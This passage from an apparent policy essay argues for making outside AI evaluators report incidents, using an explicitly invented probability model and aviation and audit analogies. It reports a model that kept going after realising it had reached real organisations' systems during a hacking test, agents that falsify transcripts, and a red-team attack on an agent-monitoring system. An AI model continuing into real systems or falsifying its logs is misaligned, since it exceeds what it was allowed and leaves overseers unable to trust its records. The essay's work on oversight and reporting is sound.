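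Some evidence suggests that companies tolerate criticism. METR's August report contradicted part of OpenAI's first explanation of the attack. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI signed an agreement for further work the following month. But OpenAI had consented to all of this, so we don't know how it would treat an evaluator that went to the authorities against its wishes.

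The best reply to the objection is to stop relying on companies' consent. The same reader suggested that the law should make companies submit to an investigation once an incident passes a certain severity. Plant operators and airlines must admit inspectors or investigators, so they cannot retaliate by withdrawing access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would also have to describe in its assessment any material limit on its access, so if a developer held back records, the Commerce Department would receive a written complaint.

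A law that compels access can only reach documents that exist. Staff who expect an outsider to read their messages may put less in writing, as happens in businesses that fear litigation. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. An access law would therefore need to specify which logs a developer must keep and for how long. METR's study of falsified transcripts suggests that the law should also require developers to protect those logs from the AI agents themselves.

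Compulsory access also works only where the government has power over the developer. The US government could impose it on OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain would find that much harder, since the White House persuaded both companies to withhold models from AISI for several weeks in September. If Parliament gave AISI a duty to report without guaranteed access to models, a company that disliked the duty could delay giving AISI its models. The objection is therefore much stronger against a British duty than an American one.

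### A calculation with invented numbers

A rough model helps to show how much access a duty could lose before it did more harm than good. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an incident happens inside a developer and the public has no other way to learn of it. An outside evaluator will report it only if every one of these holds:

- **Coverage.** The developer has an outside evaluator at the time (0.8).
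- **Visibility.** The incident leaves a trace in something the evaluator can see (0.3).
- **Recognition.** The evaluator understands what the trace means (0.6).
- **Permission.** The contract and the law allow a report (0.5).
- **Willingness.** The evaluator decides to make one (0.5).

Each figure is the chance of that step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of a report is their product:

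0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.036, or about 3.6%

A legal duty acts on the last two steps, because it overrides the contract and makes silence risky. Suppose it raises both to 0.95. The chance then depends on how the developer responds:

| | No duty | Duty, same access | Duty, reduced access | Duty and compulsory access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Visibility | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
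| Recognition | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Permission | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Willingness | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Chance of a report** | **3.6%** | **13%** | **4.3%** | **32%** |

If access stays the same, the duty makes a report more than three times as likely. If developers respond by cutting visibility from 0.3 to 0.1, nearly all of the gain disappears. The break-even point is where the two products are equal:

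visibility = 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.083

The duty would produce fewer reports than having no duty if evaluators' access fell below about 0.083, which would require developers to remove more than 72% of what evaluators can see. Coverage and recognition cancel out of this calculation, so wrong guesses about them would not change the result, provided the duty leaves them unchanged.

The value of a duty depends heavily on how free evaluators already are to report. If permission and willingness were already 0.8 each, a duty would add less, and developers could cancel the gain by cutting visibility by only 29%. A duty is therefore most worth the risk where contracts are strict and evaluators are nervous about reporting. It might not be worth the risk for an evaluator that already had a contractual right to report incidents.

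On the figures in the last column, evaluators would report about 9% of incidents if access were compulsory but reporting were not, which is less than they would report under a duty with unchanged access. With both compulsory access and a duty, they would report 32%. About two in three incidents would still go unreported, mostly because the evaluator never saw a trace or did not understand it. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, it seems likely that no evaluator saw the early security alerts, in which case a duty to report would not have helped.

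The model leaves out some harms and benefits. Evaluators also advise developers on their safeguards, and a developer that hid its records from them would lose that advice. A duty could therefore do harm overall even with visibility somewhat above 0.083. But a developer that expects its evaluator to report an incident has a good reason to report it first. Section 10A relies on this effect by giving the company a day to notify the SEC before the auditor has to. If developers do report first, the number of reports from evaluators will understate what the duty achieves.

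### When a tester also has to report

Testing, unlike a financial audit, depends on candour. METR caught Anthropic's understatement about its research speed because the company had shown METR a more candid version. Engineers who talk freely to an evaluator about a problem they only half understand might stop if anything they said could reach a regulator within days.

Aviation dealt with this by dividing the work. NASA collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes, the NTSB investigates crashes and the FAA enforces the rules. AI evaluators could similarly keep ordinary findings confidential while another body investigates. The short list of events suggested above would also help, because staff would know in advance which facts an evaluator would have to report. An engineer could still admit that a test was badly designed without starting an official inquiry.

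Dividing the work would not entirely remove the tension, since somebody would still have to make the first report. But a company would have to report the events on such a list anyway under a law like the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator who reported a theft of weights would therefore do little harm to an honest developer, and would mainly affect one that had hoped to keep the theft quiet.

Another conflict arises when the tester causes the incident. In July, AISI's own cybersecurity tests exposed real people to AI agents. The three Anthropic incidents disclosed that month also began in an outside company's test environment, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The security firm Irregular was running hacking exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, and Claude reached the live systems of three organisations. One of the models,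 Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real system.

An evaluator in that position would be reporting its own mistake. It might delay, or describe the event as a failure of the model when its own set-up was partly to blame. AISI did neither in July, but it is unwise to assume that every tester will behave as well. The developer has the opposite incentive, so it makes sense to require both to report and let the recipient compare their accounts.

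Reports should then go to neither of them. If every British report went to AISI, AISI would have received the first report about itself. The early NTSB had a similar problem because it belonged to the Department of Transportation, whose decisions it sometimes had to criticise. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Commerce Department, which also runs CAISI, so a report about an incident that CAISI caused during a test would go to CAISI's parent department.
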